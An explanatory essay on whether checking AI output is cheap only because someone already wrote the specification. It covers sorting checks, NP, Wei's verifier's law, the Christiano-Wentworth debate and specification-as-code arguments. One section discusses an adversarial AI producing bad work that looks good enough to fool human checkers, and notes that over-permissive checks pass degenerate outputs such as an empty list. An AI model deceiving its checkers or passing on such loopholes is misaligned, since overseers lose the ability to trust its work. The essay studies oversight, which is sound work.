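# Is verification cheap only because someone has already written the specification?

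## What a specification is and how it can be wrong

When an AI system writes a program, a proof or an essay, somebody has to decide whether the result is acceptable. Computer scientists call this verification, and it matters for AI safety because checking an answer often looks much easier than producing one. Sudoku is the usual example. Filling in the grid can be painstaking (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*), while checking a completed puzzle takes seconds. If the work people give to AI is like that, a person could supervise a system much better at the work than they are just by checking its output.

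But the Sudoku player did not write the rules of Sudoku. According to the hidden-generation objection, verification looks easy only because nobody has counted the work of writing the standard that the checker applies. Judging that objection requires understanding what such a standard is and how it can be wrong.

### Intent, specification, output and check

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a programmer asking a coding assistant to remove duplicates from a list of integers. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer might want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, and another might want 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that was repeated. The *intent* is what the person wants, whether or not anyone has written it down.

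A *specification* is a standard, fixed apart from any given output, that settles which outputs count as acceptable. For the second person, Lahiri offers this one: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. The *output* is whatever the AI hands over. Here it is a one-line program, and the typical one, according to Lahiri, keeps one copy of each number. *Checking* means comparing the output with the specification. This program fails a check against the second person's standard and would pass a check against the first person's, although not a character of the program has changed in between. (A program is acceptable if it returns an acceptable result on every valid input, so most of what follows deals with results directly.)

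In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Hillel Wayne argues that a specification corresponds to a set of possible programs, rather than being a very detailed answer. Any actual program is one member of the set. Suppose a business person asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. The set contains phone apps, command-line scripts and many other programs that this person would hate. Specifying "a textbox on a website" makes the set much smaller, but still leaves open whether a mile is 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres. Wayne calls a specification sufficient once the person would be satisfied with any reasonable member of the set, however much remains undecided. A footnote rules out unreasonable members, such as a converter that also mines cryptocurrency.

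### Tests, formal specifications and rubrics

Most of the standards that people use to check AI output belong to one of three kinds.

A *test* runs a program on a particular input and compares the output with the correct result. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on where those correct results come from, uses the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Suppose the function returns "false" for 1900. To know whether that is right, the tester needs the rule that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The source of the correct result is called the *test oracle*. According to the review, the input and the program are easy to set up, and the oracle is the difficult part of a test.

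A *formal specification* is a logical statement about inputs and outputs in a language precise enough for a machine to process. Lahiri's standard for removing duplicates becomes one when somebody writes it as two lines of code. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly larger example, for a function that sorts only every third element of a list. The statement has three clauses: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the elements at every third position are in non-decreasing order, and all other elements stay where they were. The statement does not include a method for sorting. A statement like this covers all inputs, whereas a test covers only one, and software called a verifier can try to prove that a program satisfies it for all of them.

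Neither method suits essays or medical advice, so people write a *rubric* for these, a list of criteria, usually with points attached. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) gives a 100-point rubric for Korean writing, with 40 points for content, 10 for organization and 50 for expression. One criterion awards 10 points if the number of spelling errors is below 1% of the number of words, which is an almost mechanical check. Another criterion, creativity of content, requires judgment. In automated grading, a second language model, the *judge model*, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that a program cannot directly compute whether an answer satisfies the criteria, because they are written in ordinary prose.

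### The sorting example

Sorting is about the simplest task for which a specification can be wrong. The example here is Brown University's *Sortacle* assignment, in which students write a checker for programs that sort people by age.

Suppose the input to a sorting program is Ana, aged 30, Ben, aged 30, and Cy, aged 25. The obvious specification is "the output is in order of age". It accepts the correct answer, but it also accepts the empty list, which contains no people to be out of order. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list would therefore pass every time. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input rules out the empty list, but still allows Cy, Ana, Ana, which is in order but leaves out Ben.

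The repair is to add "and is a rearrangement of the input", but even this is easy to get wrong. Wrenn, Nelson and Krishnamurthi (2020), in *Using Relational Problems to Teach Property-Based Testing*, split correct sorting into three properties: same size, same elements, and right order. They used these to grade the checkers that students had written for the Brown assignment. But their "same elements" property compared sets, which ignore repetition. For the input 1, 1, 2, the incorrect output 1, 2, 2 therefore satisfies all three properties, because it has the same size, contains the same set of values, and is in order. A year later, Nelson, Rivera and colleagues (2021), including all three original researchers, conceded that the earlier properties "do not actually imply correctness". A correct specification must require each value to occur as many times in the output as in the input.

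The first study, which contained the slip, analysed 202 student checkers and found 50 of them faulty. The second corrected the property, used a much larger set of automatically generated tests, and found those 50 and 33 more. Of the 50 faults in the first count, 34 involved a failure to enforce "same elements" and only 4 a failure to enforce the order. People who specify sorting tend to remember the order but forget to require that the output contain the same elements as the input, which seems too obvious to state.

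Ana and Ben are the same age, and the assignment explicitly allows either order, so "Cy, Ana, Ben" and "Cy, Ben, Ana" are both correct. A student in a hurry may well skip the properties and instead require the program's output to match that of a sorter known to be correct. If that sorter puts Ana first, the check will reject a correct program that puts Ben first. The table applies four candidate specifications to four outputs.

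| Specification | Empty list | Cy, Ana, Ana | Cy, Ana, Ben | Cy, Ben, Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order of age | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| In order, same length as the input | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| In order, a rearrangement of the input | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Identical to one known sorter's output | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects |

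Only the "rearrangement" row matches the assignment, but a different intent would change that. For someone who wants people of equal age to stay in their original order, the row accepts too much, because it accepts Cy, Ben, Ana.

### Over-permissive and over-strict

For an input $x$, let $I(x)$ be the set of outputs that the intent allows and $S(x)$ the set that the specification accepts. The specification is *over-permissive* if, for some $x$, $S(x)$ contains an output that is not in $I(x)$. It is *over-strict* if, for some $x$, $I(x)$ contains an output that is not in $S(x)$. It is right when $S(x) = I(x)$ for every $x$. One specification can have both faults. For example, a checker that compares sets of elements and also requires alphabetical order among ties will accept some wrong sorts and reject some correct ones.

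Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, show both faults on another textbook task, finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, or returning -1 if the number is absent. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting positions from zero, the leftmost 20 is at position 1. A specification that asks only for a position holding a 20 also accepts position 3, so it is over-permissive. One that forgets about -1 rejects the correct answer to a search for 24, so it is over-strict. (The research literature tends to say "sound" and "complete" instead, but Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound when it accepts nothing wrong, and Lahiri calls it sound when it rejects nothing right. The plainer words avoid the collision.)

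Experts miss these faults too. Lahiri reports a specification that GPT-4 wrote for "find the elements common to two lists" and that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs and the result to have no repeats. The empty list always satisfies both conditions. The fix was to change "if" to "if and only if", so that every common element must also be in the result. Lahiri's own standard for removing duplicates has a smaller fault. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, it accepts 1, 1, 3, 4, because each number in that list occurs once in the input and none of the required numbers is missing. It also accepts 4, 3, 1. The request didn't mention order, so whether this is a fault depends on whether the person cares about it.

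Lahiri worries most about that last point. We can test a program against a specification, but only the person whose intent the specification is supposed to capture can say with authority whether it is right.

### What passing a check shows

An output that passes a check is in $S(x)$, but the check doesn't show whether it is also in $I(x)$. Likewise, a rejected output disagrees with the specification, but the error may be in the specification itself.

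A more powerful method of checking does not fix a wrong specification. Tests try a program on finitely many inputs, so a program can pass them all and still violate the specification on another input. A machine-checked proof covers every valid input, but it still shows only that the program meets the specification as written. If the specification requires only that the program return a list in order of age, a program that always returns the empty list can be proved correct. Agarwal and colleagues write that when AI-written code comes with a proof, the guarantee is "only useful if the specification is right".

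### The class NP

The idea that checking is easier than finding has an exact form in the theory of computation, and discussions of AI oversight often borrow its prestige. Cook (2022), in *The P Versus NP Problem*, gives the standard definitions. They concern yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given number is composite, meaning that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer quickly. The class NP contains those for which a "yes" has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check quickly. Formally, write $L$ for the set of inputs whose answer is yes. Then $L$ is in NP if there is a number $k$ and a quickly computable relation $R$ such that, for every input $x$,

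$$x \in L \iff \exists y \,\bigl(|y| \le |x|^k \text{ and } R(x,y)\bigr).$$

Here $y$ is the proposed solution, or certificate, and the bars denote length. For composite numbers, $R(x,y)$ holds when $y$ lies strictly between 1 and $x$ and divides $x$. For example, dividing 8,051 by 83 gives exactly 97, which proves that 8,051 is composite. Finding the 83 is harder, and a common form of internet encryption relies on the difficulty of finding such divisors for numbers hundreds of digits long.

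Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026. The two are equal if we can quickly solve every problem whose solutions we can quickly check in this sense. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists expect that they are not equal.

In this definition, $R$ is the specification, and it is given from the start. The theory counts the steps it takes to evaluate $R$ on a given $x$ and $y$, but not the effort of coming up with $R$. This hardly matters for composite numbers, since $R$ just states what "composite" means and so cannot fail to match the intent. Cook recognises that other work is different, writing that a fast way of solving NP problems could help with designing aeroplane wings, creating physical theories or even composing music, but only to the extent that someone can find an efficient algorithm for recognising a good result.

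### Three costs

Checking therefore has three costs, and it helps to keep them apart.

Somebody has to write the specification. Yang and colleagues wrote formal specifications for all 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The work took researchers with years of theorem-proving experience several person-weeks. Each specification only has to be written once, so the effort of writing it matters less the more outputs it is used to check.

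Somebody then has to run the check on every output. Comparing two numbers takes almost no computation, but a rubric needs a judge model to consider each criterion. Formal specifications can be surprisingly hard to check even on small examples. When Yang and colleagues asked language models from late 2025 and earlier to prove that known correct results satisfied the human-written specifications, the best model succeeded on every test case for only 50 of the 164 problems.

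Finally, a check can give the wrong verdict. An over-permissive specification accepts bad work, and the person who relied on the check has to deal with the faults later. An over-strict one rejects good work, which is then thrown away or needlessly repaired. A judge model can make either error by misapplying the rubric, even if the rubric is faultless.

Making a specification easier to write or faster to check can make it accept wrong outputs. For a sorting program, "the output is in order" takes a moment to write and almost no time to check, but it accepts an empty list whatever the input was.

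## The case that checking is cheap

Most people who call checking cheap accept that writing a specification takes effort, but they think the effort is small compared with the benefit. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, set out this view in a July 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve.

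### Wei's examples

His list includes sudoku and crosswords. It also includes a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. He also mentions BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are short, obscure facts. Finding an answer can mean browsing hundreds of websites, but someone who has a proposed answer can search directly for whether it meets the conditions in the question. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls, such as web searches, that language models made on questions of this type. On most tasks, checking an answer took fewer calls than finding it, and the gap grew as the tasks got harder.

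The Instagram example is weaker than the others because a quick check covers only the intended behavior that is visible on the screen. A layperson can see that a photo uploads and appears, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or would keep working with a hundred million users.

Wei doesn't claim that all tasks are easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code often takes as much work as writing it. Sometimes checking is harder. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether the diet is good for people would take years.

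Language models show a similar split when they do the checking. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Sudoku and a logic problem called 3SAT were among the tasks that models checked most accurately relative to how well they solved them. The paper points out that both take exponential time to solve but not to check, and says that multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) has no such gap. But a product of large matrices can be checked faster than it can be computed by the schoolbook method. To check a claim that $AB = C$, one can compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, where $r$ is a random column of zeros and ones. For $n$-by-$n$ matrices this takes on the order of $n^2$ steps, against $n^3$ for schoolbook multiplication. A wrong $C$ fails the comparison at least half the time, so repeating it a few times with new random columns will almost certainly expose the error. This method speeds up the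 check without changing the specification, $C = AB$, which took no effort to write.

### Verifier's law

Wei cares about all this because of training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Anyone who can score attempts automatically can therefore train a model on the task. Wei's "verifier's law" says that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He names five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense:

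- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A checker can handle many solutions at once.
- The verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- The checker can rank solutions, and not merely pass or fail them.

Speed and scale concern how much work it takes to run the check. Agreement and a close match with real quality concern whether the specification fits the intent. Nothing on the list covers the work of writing the specification. That is reasonable for Wei's purpose, since a law about what a developer can train with a given checker doesn't need to account for the work of making the checker. But it means verifier's law doesn't answer the hidden-generation objection, because the law could be exactly right even if checkers were prohibitively hard to build.

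The evidence for the law is also weaker than it looks. Wei observes that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have every property on the list except ranking, and that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks proposed. He adds that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. If so, we would see AI solve many easily checked benchmarks even if it were improving just as fast at work that nobody knows how to score.

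### Work done in advance

The essay's short passage on improving the asymmetry bears most directly on the objection. Wei says that people can make a task easier to check by "front-loading some research about the task". With an answer key, checking the final answer to a competition maths problem is trivial. With thorough test cases, nobody has to read a program to judge it, as on the programming-practice site Leetcode. Sometimes the preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones is enough to check many answers, but someone still has to look up the obscure ones.

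So Wei concedes that easy checking can depend on earlier work, which he treats as an investment. How much this supports the objection depends on what that work was.

Checking an answer in competition maths is quick because someone has already solved the problem. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* describes answer keys as "privileged information", meaning information that we don't know how to produce from the problem and the proposed solution alone. It argues that without the key, checking becomes almost as hard as solving, because you can tell little from a final answer alone about how someone reached it. The objector is right about this case, at least the first time someone uses the key.

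BrowseComp's answer key took much less work to produce. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the question writers started from a fact they already knew and added conditions until that fact was the only answer. They made sure that a few simple searches did not reveal it and that the leading models of the time failed to find it. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, they added more conditions. Nobody had to do the long search that is needed to answer the finished question. In the same way, anyone can make a hard factoring problem by multiplying two large primes.

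Working backwards from a known answer is a good way to make exams and training data, but it doesn't help someone who has a question and doesn't know the answer. The answer key may also omit correct answers, because the writer knows that the chosen fact meets the question's conditions but can't be certain that nothing else on the web does.

Tasks that ask for a complete list are the worst case for front-loading. The answer key is the list itself, and *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) notes that if such a task is really hard for an AI, it is just as hard for the people who have to compile the key and make sure nothing is missing. Sudoku is at the opposite extreme. Its rules don't contain the solution to any grid, and a person can write them without ever having solved one.

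Even where the objector is right about the first use, Wei's concession does not imply that later checks take as much work as solving. Someone has to solve a maths problem once to produce its answer key, but the key can then mark any number of attempts, which makes it valuable in training.

### Sending back the borderline cases

The discussion so far has assumed that the specification must match the intent. In 2022, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, made an argument that implies it often doesn't have to.

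He was replying to *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by another alignment researcher, John Wentworth. Wentworth objected that people take their intuition about checking from the class NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. He called it "a less impressive claim" that verification is easier than generation among problems for which verification is easy. As a counterexample, he noted that writing a program that eventually halts is trivial, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

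Christiano answered that someone who sets a task doesn't have to judge a result that is hard to check, because they can ask for another. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. Someone can do it easily by making a 12-inch pile. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and some philosophical clarification of what "tall" means, but the person who wanted the sand can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts might get one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. They can tell the programmer to try again without working out whether this one halts.

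In the terms of the previous section, Christiano's checker is using a deliberately over-strict specification. A specification that is exactly right has to satisfy $S(x) = I(x)$, so its author must decide every borderline case correctly. A strict one only has to satisfy

$$S(x) \subseteq I(x) \quad \text{and} \quad S(x) \neq \emptyset$$

for every input $x$. Everything it accepts must be good, and there must be something for it to accept. That can be far easier to write. "At least 12 inches" needs no theory of tallness.

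Other people in the thread gave more practical examples. One pointed out that a program with no loops and no recursive calls (a function calling itself) always halts, and a checker can confirm this just by reading the code. Another mentioned websites that let users post text in a simple format such as Markdown, but not in HTML, the full language of web pages. Plenty of HTML is harmless, but it is hard to tell which, so the sites refuse all of it.

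A checker can also demand evidence along with the answer. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of a certificate of primality. Proving that a large number is prime takes a great deal of computation, but the proof can produce a certificate that others can verify quickly. Some optimization methods similarly produce a certificate that a solution is the best possible, so a phone can check what a powerful computer found. If the certificate is too hard to follow, the checker can ask for a clearer one. This gives the producer more work, which is worthwhile if the producer is a machine.

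Almost every useful program contains a loop, so a rule strict enough to forbid loops would reject nearly all the programs anyone wants, and loosening the rule brings back some of the work it saved. A specification also has to be strict about the right things. If the specification for sorting people is "in order of age", adding that people of equal age must appear alphabetically makes it reject more outputs, but it still accepts the empty list. The author has to understand the intent well enough to know that everything the specification accepts is acceptable, even without knowing exactly how much looser it could have been.

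### When the producer is trying to fool the checker

Wentworth replied that checking is hardest against an adversary. The checker must handle every possible output, and a hostile producer will look for a bad one that looks clearly good, so asking for a clearer case doesn't help. He thought Christiano's everyday examples, such as reviewing papers and catching fraud, were easy only because nobody expects the checker to catch everything. If missing a problem in a paper meant a death sentence, he wrote, almost nobody would think themselves competent to review one.

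Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write a paper on those terms either. For delegating work to AI, he thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud was enough. He agreed that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, since a defender has to search everywhere for a single flaw that an attacker could have hidden anywhere. But a flaw is usually easy to confirm once found, so other AI systems could search for flaws while people check their reports. He had looked at some entries from a contest for innocent-looking but malicious programs, and thought laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

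Wentworth was not persuaded, because he said people would mostly not know about flaws they couldn't recognize even with help, so the apparent absence of such flaws proves little. Christiano thought this could be tested by looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. He proposed settling disputes about software flaws by having someone carry out the attack.

Christiano has the stronger argument for claims that a particular flaw exists, because one demonstration is enough to prove them. But as another commenter objected, fixing every flaw that an AI reports doesn't show that none remain, because that is a claim about all inputs.

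With a strict specification, someone has to show once that nothing it accepts can be bad, instead of showing that each new output is free of hidden faults. This is still a claim about all inputs. For programs without loops or recursion, a short argument is enough, and an adversary can't get around it. For a website's text format, engineers can rule out most bad inputs, but attackers will look for whatever they missed. For a business strategy or a research plan, it is hard to see what the argument would look like.

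Wentworth returned to the disagreement in 2024, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, this time with an argument that didn't involve an adversary. He wrote that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed when he bought it. His example in the comments was a desk, chair and screen that put his neck at an awkward angle, which he noticed only when it started to hurt. One reply was that this confuses "verification is easier than generation" with "verification is easy", since checking that a chair is comfortable is still easier than building one. Wentworth answered that, for AI risk, one essential property that is hard to verify would be enough to prevent people from delegating alignment work.

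Both can be right. The buyer's check takes much less work than making a chair, but it also passes some chairs it should reject, because the buyer didn't know to ask about necks. The comparison with making a chair is therefore fair only if the buyer can accept what the check misses.

### When a specification is worth writing

People who argue that checking takes little effort only need there to be enough tasks where writing a specification is less trouble than doing without one, even if some specifications are hard to write.

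The clearest such tasks have a standard that leaves out nearly everything hard about the solution. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*, says that traditional software "easily automates what you can specify", while the new kind easily automates what you can verify. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar contrast. In its model of automation, handing a task to an AI is safe if the AI costs less than a worker's wage and human checking costs less than a set limit, however expensive it would be to specify the task in full. "Specify" here means spelling out the task, as older automation required. A checker still needs a standard for the result, but that standard can be much smaller than a full specification of the task.

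Wei has a good example, from problems that Google's AlphaEvolve system works on by generating candidate solutions and scoring them: find the smallest hexagon that fits 11 hexagons of unit size. The standard is that the eleven must lie inside without overlapping, and that smaller is better. Anyone can write that with no idea of how to arrange them. (Shortness alone is not enough. The answer key to a maths problem may be a single number, and it still costs a full solution.)

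For software, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann makes the strongest claim, in *Prediction* (2025). His example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which by 2009 had 8,700 lines of code. Proving the code correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a person-day per line of code. Kleppmann expects AI to take over writing proofs, and its mistakes would hardly matter because a small, trustworthy program can reject any invalid proof. People would still have to write the specification, which he calls "vastly easier and quicker" than writing a proof by hand. That may well be so, but the objector was comparing the specification with the program, and the seL4 figures don't cover that comparison. Kleppmann also says that reading and writing formal specifications still takes expertise and careful thought.

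A specification can also be worth writing because people find it easier to agree on than the solution. Two programmers who would choose different sorting methods can accept the same definition of a sorted list, and then neither has to trust the other's code. Strict terms also make agreement easier, since a buyer and a seller will agree on what counts as 12 inches sooner than on what counts as "tall".

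A specification that will check many outputs, like the tests behind a Leetcode problem, can be worth writing even when it takes as much work as a solution. It is much less worthwhile for someone who needs a complete list of Dutch soccer players just once. The answer key would be as long as the list and take as long to compile, and there would be no other outputs to check with it.

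## The case that specifying is part of the work

For the list of Dutch soccer players, writing the answer key and doing the task are the same job. People who raise the hidden-generation objection think that something like this happens far more often than it seems to. But they don't all claim the same thing, and the objection comes in three strengths:

- *Specifying is solving.* Anyone who has written down exactly what counts as a good answer has thereby produced one.
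- *Specifying costs about as much as solving.* The jobs differ, but they take similar amounts of effort, so a specification saves little unless it checks many outputs.
- *Specifying costs something, and people leave it out of the count.* The cost may be small, but a fair comparison of checking with solving has to include it.

Wei grants that checking is easy because of work done in advance. The dispute is about the two bolder claims.

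### Gonzalez on Symphony

The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez put the boldest claim in the title of a 2026 blog post, *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*. She disputes the idea that engineers can become managers who write specification documents and hand them to AI agents. She argues that this only works if specifying the work takes less effort than doing it. She thinks people believe it does because they wrongly assume that a specification document is simpler than the code.

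Gonzalez's example is Symphony, software from OpenAI that assigns coding agents to the tasks on a project-management board. OpenAI published it as a specification document with one finished program for reference, and suggested that readers have their own agents build it. Gonzalez found that much of the document reads like code. It lists the fields of data records one by one and includes a start-up routine written as a function. For failed tasks, it gives a formula under which the software waits 10 seconds before the first retry and doubles the wait each time, up to a default limit of five minutes. She is clearly right about that formula, which is practically the line of code a programmer would write.

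To explain why this had to happen, she quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who argued in the late 1970s in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* that an interface between two parties adds work as well as dividing it, because they have to communicate across it. A badly chosen interface can mean more work for both. He therefore doubted that instructing machines in ordinary language would make life easier for people. Formal symbols rule out much of the nonsense that is hard to avoid in English or Dutch.

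Gonzalez takes Dijkstra's "narrow interfaces" to mean code, but Dijkstra was praising formal symbols in general, including those of algebra. A logical statement about a program's output is as formal as the program itself. A commenter in the Lobsters thread on *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* quoted Dijkstra's view that a solid product consists of a program, a functional specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. His views support the claim that specifications need precision, but not the further claim that a precise specification is the program.

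Gonzalez also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony from the document in the language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without error messages it made no progress on the sample task of creating a blank code repository. A month later, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) described OpenAI's own experience in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*. Codex, the company's coding agent, had built the reference program in one attempt and had then "succeeded in every language" when it tried five more. They don't explain what counted as success. Gonzalez's single failure shows that an agent can't always build a working program from the document, but not that such documents usually fail.

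The document's history supports her argument more than the failed build does. According to Kotliarskyi and colleagues, OpenAI had two working versions of Symphony before anyone extracted the specification from them. The engineers then used the builds in other languages to find ambiguities in the text. So they solved the problem first, and the specification benefited from what they had learned.

Her other example is YAML, a format for configuration files. It has an extremely detailed specification and a public suite of conformance tests, yet she says the vast majority of programs that read YAML still don't fully conform. *YAML standard conformance*, part of the documentation for the YAML reader rapidyaml, also warns that many online YAML checkers don't fully conform. A program can pass the whole suite, since *Yamlrw Test Results* lists 402 of 402 cases passed. But the example is awkward for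 her title, because if a sufficiently detailed specification were code, the people who wrote the YAML specification would have written a correct YAML reader, and nobody would have had trouble producing another.

### One sixth of the length

Gonzalez reports that the Symphony specification is one sixth as long as the program that comes with it, which she considers already long. It still didn't get her a working program, and fixing each ambiguity would make it longer. She compares the likely result to the map in a Borges story that grows until it is the size of the empire.

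The same figure can be used against her argument. If the document was enough for Codex, nobody had to specify five sixths of the text. A Lobsters commenter made this argument after counting 3,388 lines of Markdown, the format of the specification, and 16,063 lines of Elixir, the language of the program, in the Symphony repository. By that count, the Markdown is about one fifth as long as the Elixir, which is still a large gap. Another commenter had the opposite experience with a prototype that an agent built from a detailed specification. After the commenter cleaned up the code, it was shorter than the specification.

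The right reading depends on whether the missing five sixths contained decisions that mattered to anyone. Length is also a poor measure of effort. One line specifying what should happen when two agents claim the same task may take longer to get right than a hundred lines that read settings from a file.

### Wayne's reply

Hillel Wayne disputes this slogan in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*. He argues that if a specification describes a set of programs, it differs from code whenever more than one program fits it. It needs no more detail once any reasonable program that fits it would be acceptable. Someone who doesn't care whether Symphony waits 10 seconds or 12 before retrying can leave out the formula. Wayne adds that researchers were generating programs from specifications before language models existed.

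The JavaScript standard shows how much a precise specification can leave open. As a Lobsters commenter explains, it is detailed enough that at least two projects have tried to derive a working interpreter from its text, with some success. But it leaves out how to reclaim memory that a program no longer needs, and it describes some data structures as simple lists while requiring them to be faster than simple lists can be. The commenter concludes that the standard is simpler than a production engine such as V8, and that nobody could get remotely close to deriving such an engine from it.

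Other software leaves very little open. *Spec-driven development doesn't work if you're too confused to write the spec* distinguishes the rules of a business from the way a program represents them. One such rule is that a loan is in default once payments are 90 days overdue. The representation is arbitrary, since the program could call the amount "loan_amount" or "principal_balance", and could store interest as a decimal or in hundredths of a percentage point. Any choice will do at first, but once a partner's system depends on it, a program that chooses differently is wrong, and the specification has to record the choice. According to the essay, this bookkeeping can dominate the work on a mature system with a dozen outside partners. Wayne's set of acceptable programs is then much smaller than it was when the project began, and the specification is correspondingly longer.

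Wayne's reply refutes the claim that specifying a task is the same as solving it, at least for tasks where people would accept more than one program. It is much weaker against the claim that specifying takes effort. He agrees that programmers will still have to write specifications, because it seems impossible to get other people to express things in formal languages. He cites Cucumber, a tool for writing tests in structured English, as a failed attempt to have business people write formal specifications.

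### When nobody knows the right output

Software testers faced a version of the objection long before AI wrote programs. A test needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the program's output is correct, and some programs don't have one. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable". People often write a program because they don't know the answer it will give, so they have nothing to compare the answer with.

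Suppose a program reports that the 1,000th prime number is 7,919. Checking that 7,919 is prime takes 23 short divisions, one for each prime up to 83, but checking that it is the 1,000th means counting the primes below it, which is what the program was supposed to do. The specification is easy to write because "the 1,000th prime" is unambiguous. Someone still has to count the primes, either to check the program's answer or to write 7,919 into a test as the expected result.

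In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) define an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and note that nobody can know it "in all but the most trivial cases". They also observe that practitioners write test plans but don't often write specifications, let alone formal ones. Much of the time, somebody just looks at the output and decides whether it seems right. They call the effort this takes the "human oracle cost". It is easy to leave out of an estimate of how long checking takes because it produces no document to count.

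Testers can work around a missing oracle. A crash is wrong whatever the right answer was. Testers can also compare a new version of a program with the old one, or use a known relationship between outputs. For example, the sine of 1.3 must equal the sine of π − 1.3, so a program that gives two different values has a fault, even if nobody knows the correct value. This kind of specification takes a minute to write, but it is too permissive, because a program that returns zero for every input would pass.

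To specify a test's expected value, a tester may have to solve the problem for that input. Testers avoid this by using a weaker standard, which some incorrect programs also meet.

### The description-length argument

Gonzalez's title is true in an exact sense that comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how much information an object contains by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes this measure as the "absolute information content" of an object, and *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) sums up the basic idea as "description = program". A string of a million zeros contains little information because a very short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

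Take a specification that a machine can check, so that a program $S$ answers yes or no to any proposed output, and suppose that $S$ accepts exactly one output, $y$. Then anyone can find $y$ without understanding the task at all. They run $S$ on every possible output, shortest first, and print the first one it accepts. The program that does this consists of $S$ and a few extra lines for the loop, which are the same for every specification. Write $|S|$ for the length of $S$, $c$ for the length of the extra lines, and $K(y)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs $y$. Then

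$$K(y) \le |S| + c, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad |S| \ge K(y) - c.$$

So a specification that accepts only one output, $y$, must contain at least as much information as the shortest description of $y$, give or take a constant. It doesn't need to contain more, because we can take the shortest program that prints $y$, add an instruction to compare the result with the proposed output, and use that as the specification. If $S$ accepts many outputs, the search stops at the first one it reaches, and the specification only has to contain as much information as the simplest acceptable output. Wayne's reply applies here, since a person who would accept many different outputs may need only a very short specification.

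The same search turns a checkable specification of a task into a program for the task, as long as every input has an acceptable output. To sort people by age, the program tries possible orders until it finds one that passes. This program is correct but too slow to use. Twenty people can stand in about 2.4 quintillion orders, so the search could take 77 years at a billion orders a second. Nearly all the ingenuity in a real sorting program goes into avoiding that search. Specifying a task therefore amounts to solving it only if computing time is unlimited.

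Sudoku makes the gap obvious. The rules and starting clues fit on a small piece of paper and determine the finished grid, so the grid contains essentially no new information. With 30 clues there are 51 empty squares and $9^{51}$ ways to fill them, a number with 49 digits. The work is in the reasoning that people and computers use instead of trying them all. The inequality limits how short a specification can be, but not how much easier it can be to write than the solution is to find.

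Specifying comes closest to solving when a task's definition already describes how to compute the answer. Pavel Panchekha, who works on formal specifications for web page layouts, gives the example of Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two. A programmer can copy that definition straight into a program. Panchekha thinks such examples mislead people, because most programs have many specifications at different levels instead of one that covers everything. Even for Fibonacci numbers, the copied definition makes a slow program. It needs about 40 billion function calls to compute the 50th number, whereas a simple loop needs about 50 additions.

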